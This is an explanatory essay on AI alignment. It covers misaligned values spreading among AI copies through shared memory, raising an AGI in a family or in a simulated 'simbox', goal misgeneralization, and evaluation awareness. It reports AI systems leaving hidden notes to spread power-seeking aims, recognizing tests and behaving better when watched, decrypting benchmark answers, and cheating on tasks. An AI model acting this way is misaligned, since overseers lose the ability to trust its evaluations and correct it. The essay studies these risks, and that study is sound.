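Copies can pass on values as well as facts through shared memory and shared updates. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* ("memetic" means passing from one mind to another), AI safety researcher Alex Mallen explains why the wrong values might spread best. Suppose a few copies want lasting influence over the world. They can get more of it if other copies share their aims, so they have a reason to write those aims into the shared memory. A copy that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Values that favor seeking influence could therefore become common even if they were rare at first, and Mallen thinks many such values are dangerous.

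In his example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It usually responds in a trivial way, but occasionally it leaves a note humans can't read that makes later instances care more about the issue. After many such notes, later instances might care enough to try to take power over the company.

A channel like this makes the 63% chance that at least one copy fails much more serious. If each affected copy won over one more every week, one affected copy could become 512 in nine weeks.

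Mallen called the risk speculative and said in 2025 that there were no clear examples. There is now some experimental evidence, though only from language models. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Das, Tay and colleagues gave agents misaligned goals or values through their instructions. Notes these agents left in memory could lead later agents to carry out the goals without being given the same instructions. Misalignment may also spread without a memory. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary models became more antisocial after playing competitive games with other models, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

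In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, one reader argued that selection among written memories would be milder than selection during training, so memories probably would not produce a power-seeking model if training had not. The reader thought the habits most likely to spread soon were careless work and cheating on tasks, and expected aims that spread quickly to win out over patient, long-term ones. Mallen replied that an AI at work has more reason to think ahead than one in training, because its project continues and its later instances can affect that project. The reader partly accepted this, but thought that a model's fixed weights would make it very hard for any text to turn the model into a schemer. This argument would not apply to a brain-like AGI, because its weights would change as it learned from the text.

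Developers could limit the spread of a bad value by giving groups of copies separate memories, or by periodically resetting copies to an earlier snapshot, though resets would erase useful learning too. Keeping memories in readable text would help people notice a bad value, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent whose personality is stored in text files can reproduce it elsewhere without stealing any weights. The channels that spread a bad value could also spread a correction, so one copy's lesson about honesty might improve the rest.

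### Diversity or a common identity

Copies that learn separately are less likely to share a blind spot, so some of them might notice when another goes wrong. But they could still share blind spots from their common upbringing. For more diversity, developers would have to raise several systems separately from the start and pay for each upbringing.

Once the copies differ, one test no longer covers them all. In Chan's first scenario, 500 companies' models updating every minute would produce 720,000 versions a day, and Chan considers current tests too expensive to run continually even on one changing model. Testers could sample copies with different life histories, but a sample can easily miss a failure that affects one copy in 1,000.

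Which arrangement is safer depends on how much harm one bad copy can do. If people can contain a few failures but not 1,000 at once, separate learning is better. If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, a 0.1% chance that all the copies fail is better than a 63% chance that at least one does. Separate learning with a memory shared by all the copies could be the worst combination, because a bad value has many chances to arise and an easy way to spread. Splitting the copies into ten groups of 100, with a separate memory for each group, would at least stop a bad value from spreading through memory to other groups.

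Developers might also try to keep the same value function in every copy and let only the world models differ. As with a frozen value function in a single system, this would preserve a common identity only while the copies' concepts stayed similar.

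## Raising an AGI instead of training it on a dataset

Some researchers propose raising an AGI much as people raise a child, among teachers who know it and respond to it, instead of training it on data collected in advance. Its developers would have good reason to take care over this upbringing, because every copy of the AGI would share it. Every person with decent values grew up roughly this way, but they all also had human brains, so whether the proposal would work depends on how much the upbringing contributed to those values.

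### From Turing's child machine to developmental robotics

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that engineers write a simpler program like a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. Teachers would use rewards and punishments, but he thought these carried too little information, so the machine would also have to take instructions in language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

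Developmental robotics took up the idea, with robots that learn in stages by acting on their surroundings. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. Its reward was its own learning progress:

reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

If the robot's error in predicting what happens when it bites a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.2. It gets no reward for an activity it has already mastered or one it can't learn to predict. The robot progressed on its own from random movements to using each toy in the way that suited that toy.

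Eppe and Oudeyer (2021) argue in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* that human intelligence adapted to a constantly changing social and cultural environment, and that AI research has mostly left this out. Developmental robots have mainly learned skills, which are easier to test than values. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* comes closer to values with a simulation in which an agent applied what it learned from one helpful behaviour to another.

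### How raising differs from training on a dataset

Developers usually shuffle a dataset, but a child's experiences come in an order, and the order matters. Under the earlier rule for updating values, with a learning rate of 0.1, a value for honesty that starts at 0 ends at 0.23 after ten rewarded honest acts followed by ten unrewarded ones. It ends at 0.65 if the unrewarded acts come first. The most recent experiences count most under this rule, so the effects of a good childhood fade as new experiences accumulate. Early lessons have to last in some other way, for instance by supplying the concepts that later lessons build on or by changing which experiences the learner seeks out.

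A child's actions also determine much of what it learns from. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to guide their paws by sight, but the ones that rode learned this only once they were free to walk around.

Children also learn differently from people than from recordings. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) gave nine-month-old American babies 12 play sessions with Mandarin speakers, and the babies became able to distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English-speaking adults tend to confuse. Babies who watched or listened to recordings of the speakers did not learn to distinguish the sounds. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people worried about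 AI's goals should look to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, who already have the job of raising other minds.

Raising an AGI differs from training it on a dataset partly in degree. Developers already train language models in stages, and models produce some of their own data during reinforcement learning. But nobody spends years getting to know one model and adjusting each lesson to it.

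### Installing social instincts first

In 2017, David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues argued for raising an AGI. They thought analogies with people were appropriate for an AGI that copies the brain's essential computations, but not for other designs. Under their proposal, researchers would first identify the inborn drives behind human social behaviour and install them, and a loving human family would then raise the system. Because such drives work before a child has concepts or language, programmers would not have to define kindness. Jilk and colleagues also suspected that a drive to interact with others helps intelligence develop, so a system without one might be less capable as well as less friendly.

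*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives another reason for this approach: people already know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the training. It also warns that a system inspired by the brain might lack safeguards that an exact copy of a brain would keep.

Herd and colleagues later added that humanlike values can outlast the reasons for them. Someone who helps the poor because God commands it may lose their faith and go on helping, since helping has become rewarding in itself. The same mechanism lets people devote themselves to stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. The researchers still thought it would be easier and safer to imitate human motivation than to write down a fixed goal that the system might reinterpret as it learned.

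Byrnes agrees that the instincts have to come first. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concentrates on two, which make it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and to think that a friend approves of you. He would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Even with the good drives, an AGI needs a way to recognize whom they apply to. People seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. An AGI with poor detectors might be indifferent to people, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

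If researchers solved all this, Byrnes thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work but might be too slow. He guesses that an AGI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, and so live through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed, those hours alone would take seven months around the clock, and less patient competitors would finish first. Several copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned, if developers could merge the copies well enough. Byrnes also suggests that an AGI might learn mostly by watching speeded-up videos, labelled to show which people it should admire. This plan might fail if the AGI were as indifferent to recordings as the babies Kuhl studied, though it need not be.

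One of the 2017 proposal's co-authors no longer considers it adequate. He now thinks the instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people with all the right instincts have still committed genocide and kept slaves.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2008, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a simpler version of the proposal, in which developers leave out the instincts and rely on kind but strict parents. He compared it to giving cold weather all the credit for an animal's thick winter fur. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always has it, because its body must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Kind parents likewise bring out a response that the child's genes have prepared. A lizard lacks the genes to benefit from college, and an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving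 childhood.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky would at least agree that a grown AI's state will depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky answered that the state will depend on how the programmers designed the young AI to depend on its environment.

He also thought it would be easier to program unconditional kindness than kindness that depends on having kind parents. That seems less certain, since nobody knows how to program either. A general tendency to imitate people might be simpler to write than a full description of kindness, and language models have learned much about human morality from the simple task of predicting text. But learning what people consider right is different from caring about it. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of psychopaths, who can know right from wrong and not care. It adds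 that a good education doesn't guarantee good behaviour even in ordinary children.

### Wolves and a chimpanzee

Byrnes notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees as members of the family, sometimes with gruesome results. Experiments can separate the effect of species from the effect of upbringing, which anecdotes about injuries can't do.

Márta Gácsi and colleagues (2005) hand-raised wolf and dog pups in the same intensive way, with a human caregiver for each pup, and tested them at three, four and five weeks. The dogs wagged their tails more, looked at people's faces more, and cried more in distress. The wolves were more likely to avoid people, and some behaved aggressively towards an experimenter they knew. So the same care produced different social behaviour within weeks of birth. But when Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) tested ten hand-raised wolves at 23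 weeks, the wolves sought out a familiar person much more than a stranger, as dogs do.

Winthrop and Luella Kellogg ran an experiment closer to the loving-family proposal. In 1931 they took in Gua, a chimpanzee of seven and a half months, and for nine months treated her like their baby son Donald, who was a little older. They reported in *The Ape and the Child* (1933) that Gua adapted well to the household and was ahead of Donald on some early tests. She never learned to talk, and Donald began to imitate her food barks. The Kelloggs stopped before Gua was a year and a half old, so their experiment doesn't show how safe she would have been as an adult.

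These animals support Yudkowsky's objection in a moderate form. Upbringing changed them, but only in ways that their species allowed.

### The real world as part of the training environment

Byrnes's second objection applies even if developers install the right instincts. Reinforcement learning engineers are used to choosing the training environment. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning at work, so its training environment would come to include the real world, which developers can't choose. He compares the developers to parents whose children behave as they were taught while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

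As a first approximation, he would mostly ignore the childhood environment. An AGI that has spent a long time in the real world will think and act in the ways its reward function and present circumstances favour.

*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) applies this argument to people. Adults change jobs, move house and fall in love, and so try ways of living that they missed or disliked as children. They tend to keep the ones that suit them. Byrnes adds that parents have surprisingly little control over a child's rewards even during childhood. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts may have that small pleasure thousands of times a day, while parents give praise only a few times a day. They may also praise a child who misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not enjoy the praise.

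An AGI's developers would be in a stronger position than parents, because they write the reward function. If they could recognize a defiant thought inside the system, they could penalize the thought itself. But this advantage comes from writing the reward function and seeing inside the system, and a warm family setting would add nothing to it.

Byrnes then qualifies the argument by saying that people from very different cultures and religions end up with different ideas of a good life, and that severe neglect can do lasting harm. With unlimited time, everyone might drift to the culture that suited them best, but an AGI could do something irreversible long before then. It could also edit its own code to make its childhood desires permanent. A commenter on the 2023 essay added that there may be far too many ways of living for anyone to try in one lifetime, so early steps can determine which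 ones a person ever reaches.

### What twins and adopted children suggest

Studies of twins and adopted children offer a check on the claim that childhood fades. Identical twins share almost all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree, researchers can divide the differences between people into three parts, using the correlation *r*ᵢ between identical twins and *r*ᶠ between fraternal twins:

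- genes: 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᶠ)
- shared family environment: 2*r*ᶠ − *r*ᵢ
- everything else, including errors of measurement: 1 − *r*ᵢ

If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, genes account for half the differences, the shared family environment for none, and everything else for the other half. *Heritability* (2025), an essay by Byrnes, reports that studies in rich countries find roughly this split for adult personality. Adopted siblings who grew up together are not much more alike as adults than two random people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* also reports that identical twins who grew up apart are about as alike as those who grew up together.

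The formulas are crude. If genes act in combination, fraternal twins will be less alike than the formulas assume. With correlations of 0.5 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins, the shared environment would explain −10% of the differences, which is impossible. Adoption studies don't have this problem, but they have a different one, because agencies don't place babies in homes at random.

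A share of zero also doesn't mean that parents have no effect. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* explains that the shared environment includes only what makes siblings more alike. If strictness makes one child obedient and another rebellious, its effect isn't counted as shared environment. If every family in a study taught its children to talk, the teaching could be essential and still explain none of the differences between the children. An AGI's childhood would certainly be unlike any in the samples, so developers can't use these studies to predict how it would turn out. Most of the estimates also concern personality, which is only loosely related to what people value.

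Byrnes also cites research of this kind in which upbringing strongly affected people's religion and political party but had little effect on how liberal or conservative they were. People seem to keep the party they grew up with and move to whichever wing of it suits them. An AGI might likewise keep calling itself honest while counting more and more half-truths as honest.

Upbringing can also introduce options that people would otherwise never consider. Someone who grows up in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most Americans have never heard of it. Byrnes doesn't expect upbringing to have this effect on options as obvious as lying, because by adulthood everyone has tried lying and found out whether it suits them.

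### The Bucharest study

Ordinary families differ too little to show what happens when a childhood lacks something basic, but Romania's orphanages, where a few staff looked after many children, provided evidence. Starting in 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half to foster families, which the project trained and supported, while the rest stayed in the usual care. Because the assignment was random, genes are unlikely to explain later differences between the two groups. A third group of children had always lived with their own families.

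| Group | Securely attached to a caregiver at 3½ | Average IQ at 4½ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 18% | 73 |
| Foster care | 49% | 81 |
| Never in an institution | 65% | 109 |

Foster care also affected traits closer to values. At about age 12, boys from the foster-care group were less callous than boys from the usual-care group, meaning they showed more guilt and more concern for others. Other problems, such as poor attention, improved little. Many children in the usual-care group left the institutions during the study, so the comparison probably understates the effect of foster care.

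Children who moved out of institutions before 18 months of age averaged 94 on a developmental test at age 3½, while those who moved after 30 months averaged 80. This might reflect a critical period, but the researchers didn't randomize the age at which children moved, and the later group had also spent longer in institutions. Some effects of early deprivation last into adulthood. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed Romanian orphans adopted by British families. Those who had spent more than six months in an orphanage still had more problems with attention and social behaviour as young adults, after many years in good homes.

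So the effects of childhood don't always fade, even when adult circumstances are good. This is compatible with the twin studies if children need a minimum level of care and differences above that level matter much less. Nobody knows what the minimum would be for an AGI. It might need a patient teacher, other young AGIs to play with, or something that children don't need at all.

### What a childhood environment could secure

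A childhood environment would do most to determine an AGI's values on its first day at work. Those early values could matter more than a person's, because a fast and capable system might do something irreversible in its first week. An honest AGI might also start protecting its honesty that week.

Childhood could also shape traits that neither the reward function nor the world determines, much as it shapes a person's accent. Teachers could show an AGI good responses that it might not discover alone, such as a way to refuse a customer without offending them. Developers could test whether leaving something out of the childhood does obvious damage, though raising many AGIs for such tests would probably require simulated childhoods.

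A good childhood could not give an AGI social instincts that its programmers had left out. Nor could developers expect it to keep an AGI honest for years in a job like the earlier sales example. For lasting honesty, they would do better to focus on the reward function and the choice of jobs.

The exception is an AGI that makes its childhood values permanent. Its upbringing, including its teachers' mistakes, would matter more than any human's.

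## Raising an AGI in a simulation and moving it to the real world

Developers can't safely raise many AGIs in different ways in the real world to compare the results, or give an AGI great power there to see what it does. In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Cannell proposed raising brain-like AGIs in a "simbox", a closed simulated world that they wouldn't know was simulated. He compares the problem to testing nuclear weapons on an Earth so crowded that any explosion would destroy a city, where the only sane option would be to test them on computers.

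### How the simulation would work

Cannell's process starts with a seed, the code for an agent's design without anything the agent has learned. He estimated that an AGI's seed would be about 100,000 lines long. Developers would raise a small population of agents from each candidate seed, using much the same technology as an advanced video game. The agents would have no access to information about humans or computers, and their world would have magic instead of advanced technology.

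The tests would begin with simple cases of empathy and build up to a takeover of the simulated world. Many agents would compete and cooperate to survive in harsh conditions until one gained absolute power. That agent would then choose whether to sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life with power of their own. Hidden human observers would judge the agents' behavior. Developers would keep the designs that did best, improve them and repeat the process, then scale up the best one for use in the real world.

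The observers' judgments would determine which designs survive, but no agent would receive them as a reward. If agents did, their value functions would learn to predict the observers' approval, and the agents would come to value looking kind as much as being kind. A reward with no visible cause might also make an agent suspect that someone was watching.

This protection is incomplete, because developers would still be selecting designs that impress the observers. Suppose 5 out of 100 designs produce reliably kind agents, and each of the other 95 has a 10% chance of passing the tests. About 9.5 bad designs then pass along with the 5 good ones, so only 34% of the survivors are good. If the bad designs passed by luck, a second round raises that share to 84%. But if they passed because their agents behave well while weak, they will pass every similar round, and the share will stay at 34%.

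Cannell wants a design that learns what other agents value and helps them get it, or that increases their "empowerment", roughly their ability to affect what happens to them. He doesn't plan to teach the agents human values in the simulation. If the design works among many kinds of agents, he expects it to work among people too. He thinks human sympathy for animals is a side effect of a similarly general mechanism. Byrnes doubts that this mechanism is so simple. He notes that even a crude animatronic robot gives him a strong, false impression of agency, and that an AGI devoted to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing.

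### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes strongly supports sandbox tests before release, but he doesn't think they are enough. Developers might run a seed in the sandbox and get a well-behaved AGI, then run the same seed with access to the real world and get a dangerous one.

Cannell agreed that a simulation can't make an AGI safe without a good design, just as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for testing image recognition, didn't solve image recognition by itself. He thinks developers could address Byrnes's worry by simulating enough scenarios to cover the likely futures. He also thinks this is in some ways easier than simulating a nuclear weapon, which requires exact physics, because intelligence and alignment work in much the same way under very different physics.

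Byrnes then asked whether the simulation would contain real people. If not, the AGI would first meet humans after its release. If so, developers would have to protect them from an AGI that was still being tested. Cannell thought people might take part early on but would not be needed later.

Byrnes also asked how one company's careful tests would stop a rival from building an untested AGI a year later. Cannell hoped that the first company with an aligned AGI would quickly pull too far ahead for the rival to matter. But this would require the careful company to build its AGI first, even though testing would slow it down.

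### Moving the mind or the recipe

Developers could release a mind that grew up in the simulation, or use the same seed to grow a new one in the real world.

| | Moving the grown mind | Moving the recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What developers release | A copy of an agent they have tested | A new agent with the same design |
| What they have observed | How this agent behaved in the simulation | How other agents with this design behaved there |
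| Main risk | Its values fit only the simulated world | Different experiences give it different values |

Byrnes's reply is about the recipe. Cannell also seems to rely mainly on it, since he wants to perfect a design that will then learn our values in our world. The cloned fish are a discouraging precedent, because they became different from one another even in nearly identical tanks.

Either kind of AGI would gain powers in the real world that no agent had in the simulation, such as the ability to copy itself, break into a bank's computers or edit its own weights. An agent's refusal to abuse magic in the simulation is only indirect evidence of what it would do with these powers. Byrnes's fictional demigod Ev had the same problem when she tested her humans only in Pleistocene Africa.

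An AGI raised in a simulation might also have values that refer to the simulated world. Suppose it cares about the villagers it grew up with. After its release, it learns that the villagers were software and that the village was built by humans it had never met. It could extend its concern to the humans, or it could keep caring only about the villagers and try to take control of the computers they run on. Its behavior in the simulation would be consistent with either outcome.

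Whichever AGI the developers release will keep learning, so the effects of growing up in the simulation may fade, as the effects of a human childhood can.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of a goal that fits only the training world is several years old and used small game-playing networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new setting remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was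 trained for.

The reward function was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape, which nobody could have worked out from its success in training.

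Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. This supports Cannell, since it means a simulation may not have to include every situation the AGI will meet. But in a maze where the goal was always somewhere near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region became quite large. The researchers also knew which feature to vary because they had designed the problem, whereas developers of an AGI would have to guess which regularities in its simulated world had become part of its values.

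Looking at the value function might not settle this. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose the moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different wrong goals.

Continued learning might help an agent recover the right goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. The standard agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, so most of those successes were probably accidental. An AGI that noticed its goal had become ambiguous could also ask its developers what they had meant, if it still cared about their answer.

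### Robots that learn in simulation

Engineers already train robots in simulations and move the results to real machines. A robot that learns in a single simulation often fails in reality because friction, weight or lighting differs slightly. One remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary these properties so widely during training that the real world is like one more variation. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another. On the real hand, the median run reached 13 targets in a row with randomization and none without it. A year later, a similar system could manipulate a Rubik's Cube even with a rubber glove on the hand, although it had never trained with one.

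These results show that coverage can work, but they are weak evidence about values. Friction is a number, and engineers can be fairly sure that real-world friction lies within the range they simulate. Nobody has a list of the real-world features that matter for kindness, let alone their ranges. When a robot hand fails, it visibly drops the block, and the engineers can improve the simulation and try again. An AGI with the wrong values could do excellent work for months before an irreversible first failure. An AGI could also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which the robot hand cannot do.

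### Whether the agents could find out

A capable agent might behave well in the simulation only because it had guessed that someone was judging it. Suppose a selfish agent thinks there is a probability *p* that its world is a test. Betraying the others would gain it *G* if the world is real and cost it *L* if it is a test. It will behave well if the expected cost is greater than the expected gain:

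*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, so *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are equal, the agent will behave well if it is more than 50% sure that it is in a test. If *G* is ten times *L*, it has to be more than 91% sure. Large temptations therefore expose a suspicious agent better than small ones, unless they make it more suspicious, as an offer of absolute power might well do.

Cannell's agents would at least know less than a language model, whose training data includes descriptions of AI safety tests. An agent raised without computers might not have the concepts to suspect that its world was a simulated test. But people wondered whether the world was an illusion long before they had computers, and an AGI might discover shortcuts in the simulation's physics. Less capable agents would be easier to deceive, but they would also be less like the system the developers meant to release.

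Developers could also watch the agents' thoughts for signs of suspicion. Cannell expects an AGI that uses language to have an inner monologue. Overseers could search and monitor this monologue, and use other tools to look deeper. John Wentworth replied that he can easily turn off his own monologue and keep thinking, and that people find much of their thinking very hard to put into words.

Evidence from language models supports Wentworth's doubts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured how well the internal activity of six open models separated test prompts from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, although the signal may partly reflect differences in style between the two kinds of prompt. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of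 being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. An overseer who read only the answers would have missed most of any test awareness the models had.

### How often current models recognize tests

By 2025, leading models were already good at recognizing tests. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. In a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, the best model scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents at work.

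Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) later tested 12 models on newer material in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Since the researchers asked directly, these scores indicate how well the models can recognize tests, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

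Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that the lab Neo Research found could tell when they were being tested.

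A model that recognizes that it is being tested can also use that knowledge to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Models also mistake real conversations for tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged whether real conversations with coding agents were tests, and about half of the verdicts were "test". An AGI that had just learned that its whole childhood was a simulation would have a better reason than these models to suspect that the real world was one too. It might behave well in case someone was still judging it, or carelessly because it thought its actions had no real consequences.

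### How behaviour changes in a test

Some models don't behave better when they think they are in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

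If simulated agents react similarly, developers could reject a good design by mistake. An agent that thought its world was a contest of strength might fight ruthlessly there, though it would be kind in a world it believed was real.

Other results suggest that tests make some models look safer than they are. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave.

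In a small experiment from November 2026, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The experiment found a large effect in a newer Anthropic model.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
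| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of a larger set of such trap tasks, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. If it behaves well mainly when it recognizes a trap, testing it with traps will make it look more honest than it is.

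Companies have published less about how evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour than about how common it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. For three other recent models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's report about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model talked so often about being in a test.

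These figures don't predict how often Cannell's agents would discover that they were in a simulation, because those agents would not have read about AI tests. But even if only some of them suspected it, good behaviour would be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a system is reliable in other settings, and this applies to simulated worlds too.

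### The ethics of deceiving the agents

Some of the simulated agents might be conscious. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious even if their developers try to prevent it, and he thinks people should care about the welfare of any that are. If he is right, Cannell's plan would mean deceiving conscious beings about their whole world, making some of them suffer in harsh conditions, and switching off those whose designs failed.

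According to Nolan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to a much smaller deception, telling its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." That sentence is not evidence of consciousness, since a language model can produce it by imitating human writing. A supporter of simulations could reply that releasing an untested AGI might harm far more beings. But if developers released an AGI raised in a simulation, they would eventually have to tell it that its world had been simulated or let it find out, and it would then have good reason to doubt whatever else they had told it.

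## Testing a system that changes after the test

Even a simulation that completely fooled the AGI would only give its developers evidence about the AGI as it was on release day. For a frozen model, such evidence stays relevant because people use the same model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a government AI safety institute relies on this when it tests a model and writes a report before the developer releases the model. The report accurately describes what people use only if the model hasn't changed since the test. The same is true of developers' own reports, known as model cards, which Chan describes as nutrition labels for models.

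### How CodeBot's test results expire

The Oxford post describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default.

Six months later, none of these results may still hold. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, so it now knows far more about exploiting them. It also gives way more easily when users argue with a refusal. Users often replied to refusals by saying that they tested security for a living, and most of them were telling the truth. A system that learns from users' satisfaction will learn to give way. If 99 out of 100 users who argue are honest, giving way in 10,000 such conversations helps 9,900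 honest users and 100 attackers. These changes happened without anyone attacking CodeBot's training or teaching it anything false. CodeBot might also have learned to recognize tests, so a retest could miss the changes.

The post compares this to a half-life, since the results become less reliable with every interaction. Nobody has measured this half-life for a widely used system whose weights change as it works, but there is evidence from agents with fixed weights and a growing memory. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents completed harmless web tasks, saved short lessons from them, and retrieved the most relevant lessons for each new task. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful web requests. In the last column, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

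| Model | Before | With lessons from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the lessons made the agents less safe, and the longer prompt had little effect. The lessons were mostly about how to get things done and rarely about when to decline. In 39% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe on a set of household tasks, the main cause was that the lessons had corrected the format of its output, which let it complete harmful tasks it had previously failed to carry out. A safety result can therefore stop being valid just because the system becomes more competent.

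Zhao and colleagues also retested agents after every 20 household tasks. Harmful behaviour rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. When the agents' experience included refusing harmful requests, they became safer but also refused more harmless ones.

### Testing the trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's whole behavioural trajectory instead of only its starting point. In their scheme, the system's internal state *z* changes after each turn according to the input *x*, the system's output *y* and the feedback *r*. One can write this as

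*z*ₙₑₓₜ = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

where *U* is the system's rule for updating itself. The state is a poor thing to test directly. It can include billions of weights, most of which correspond to no recognizable feature of behaviour, and evaluators can't compare the states of two differently built systems.

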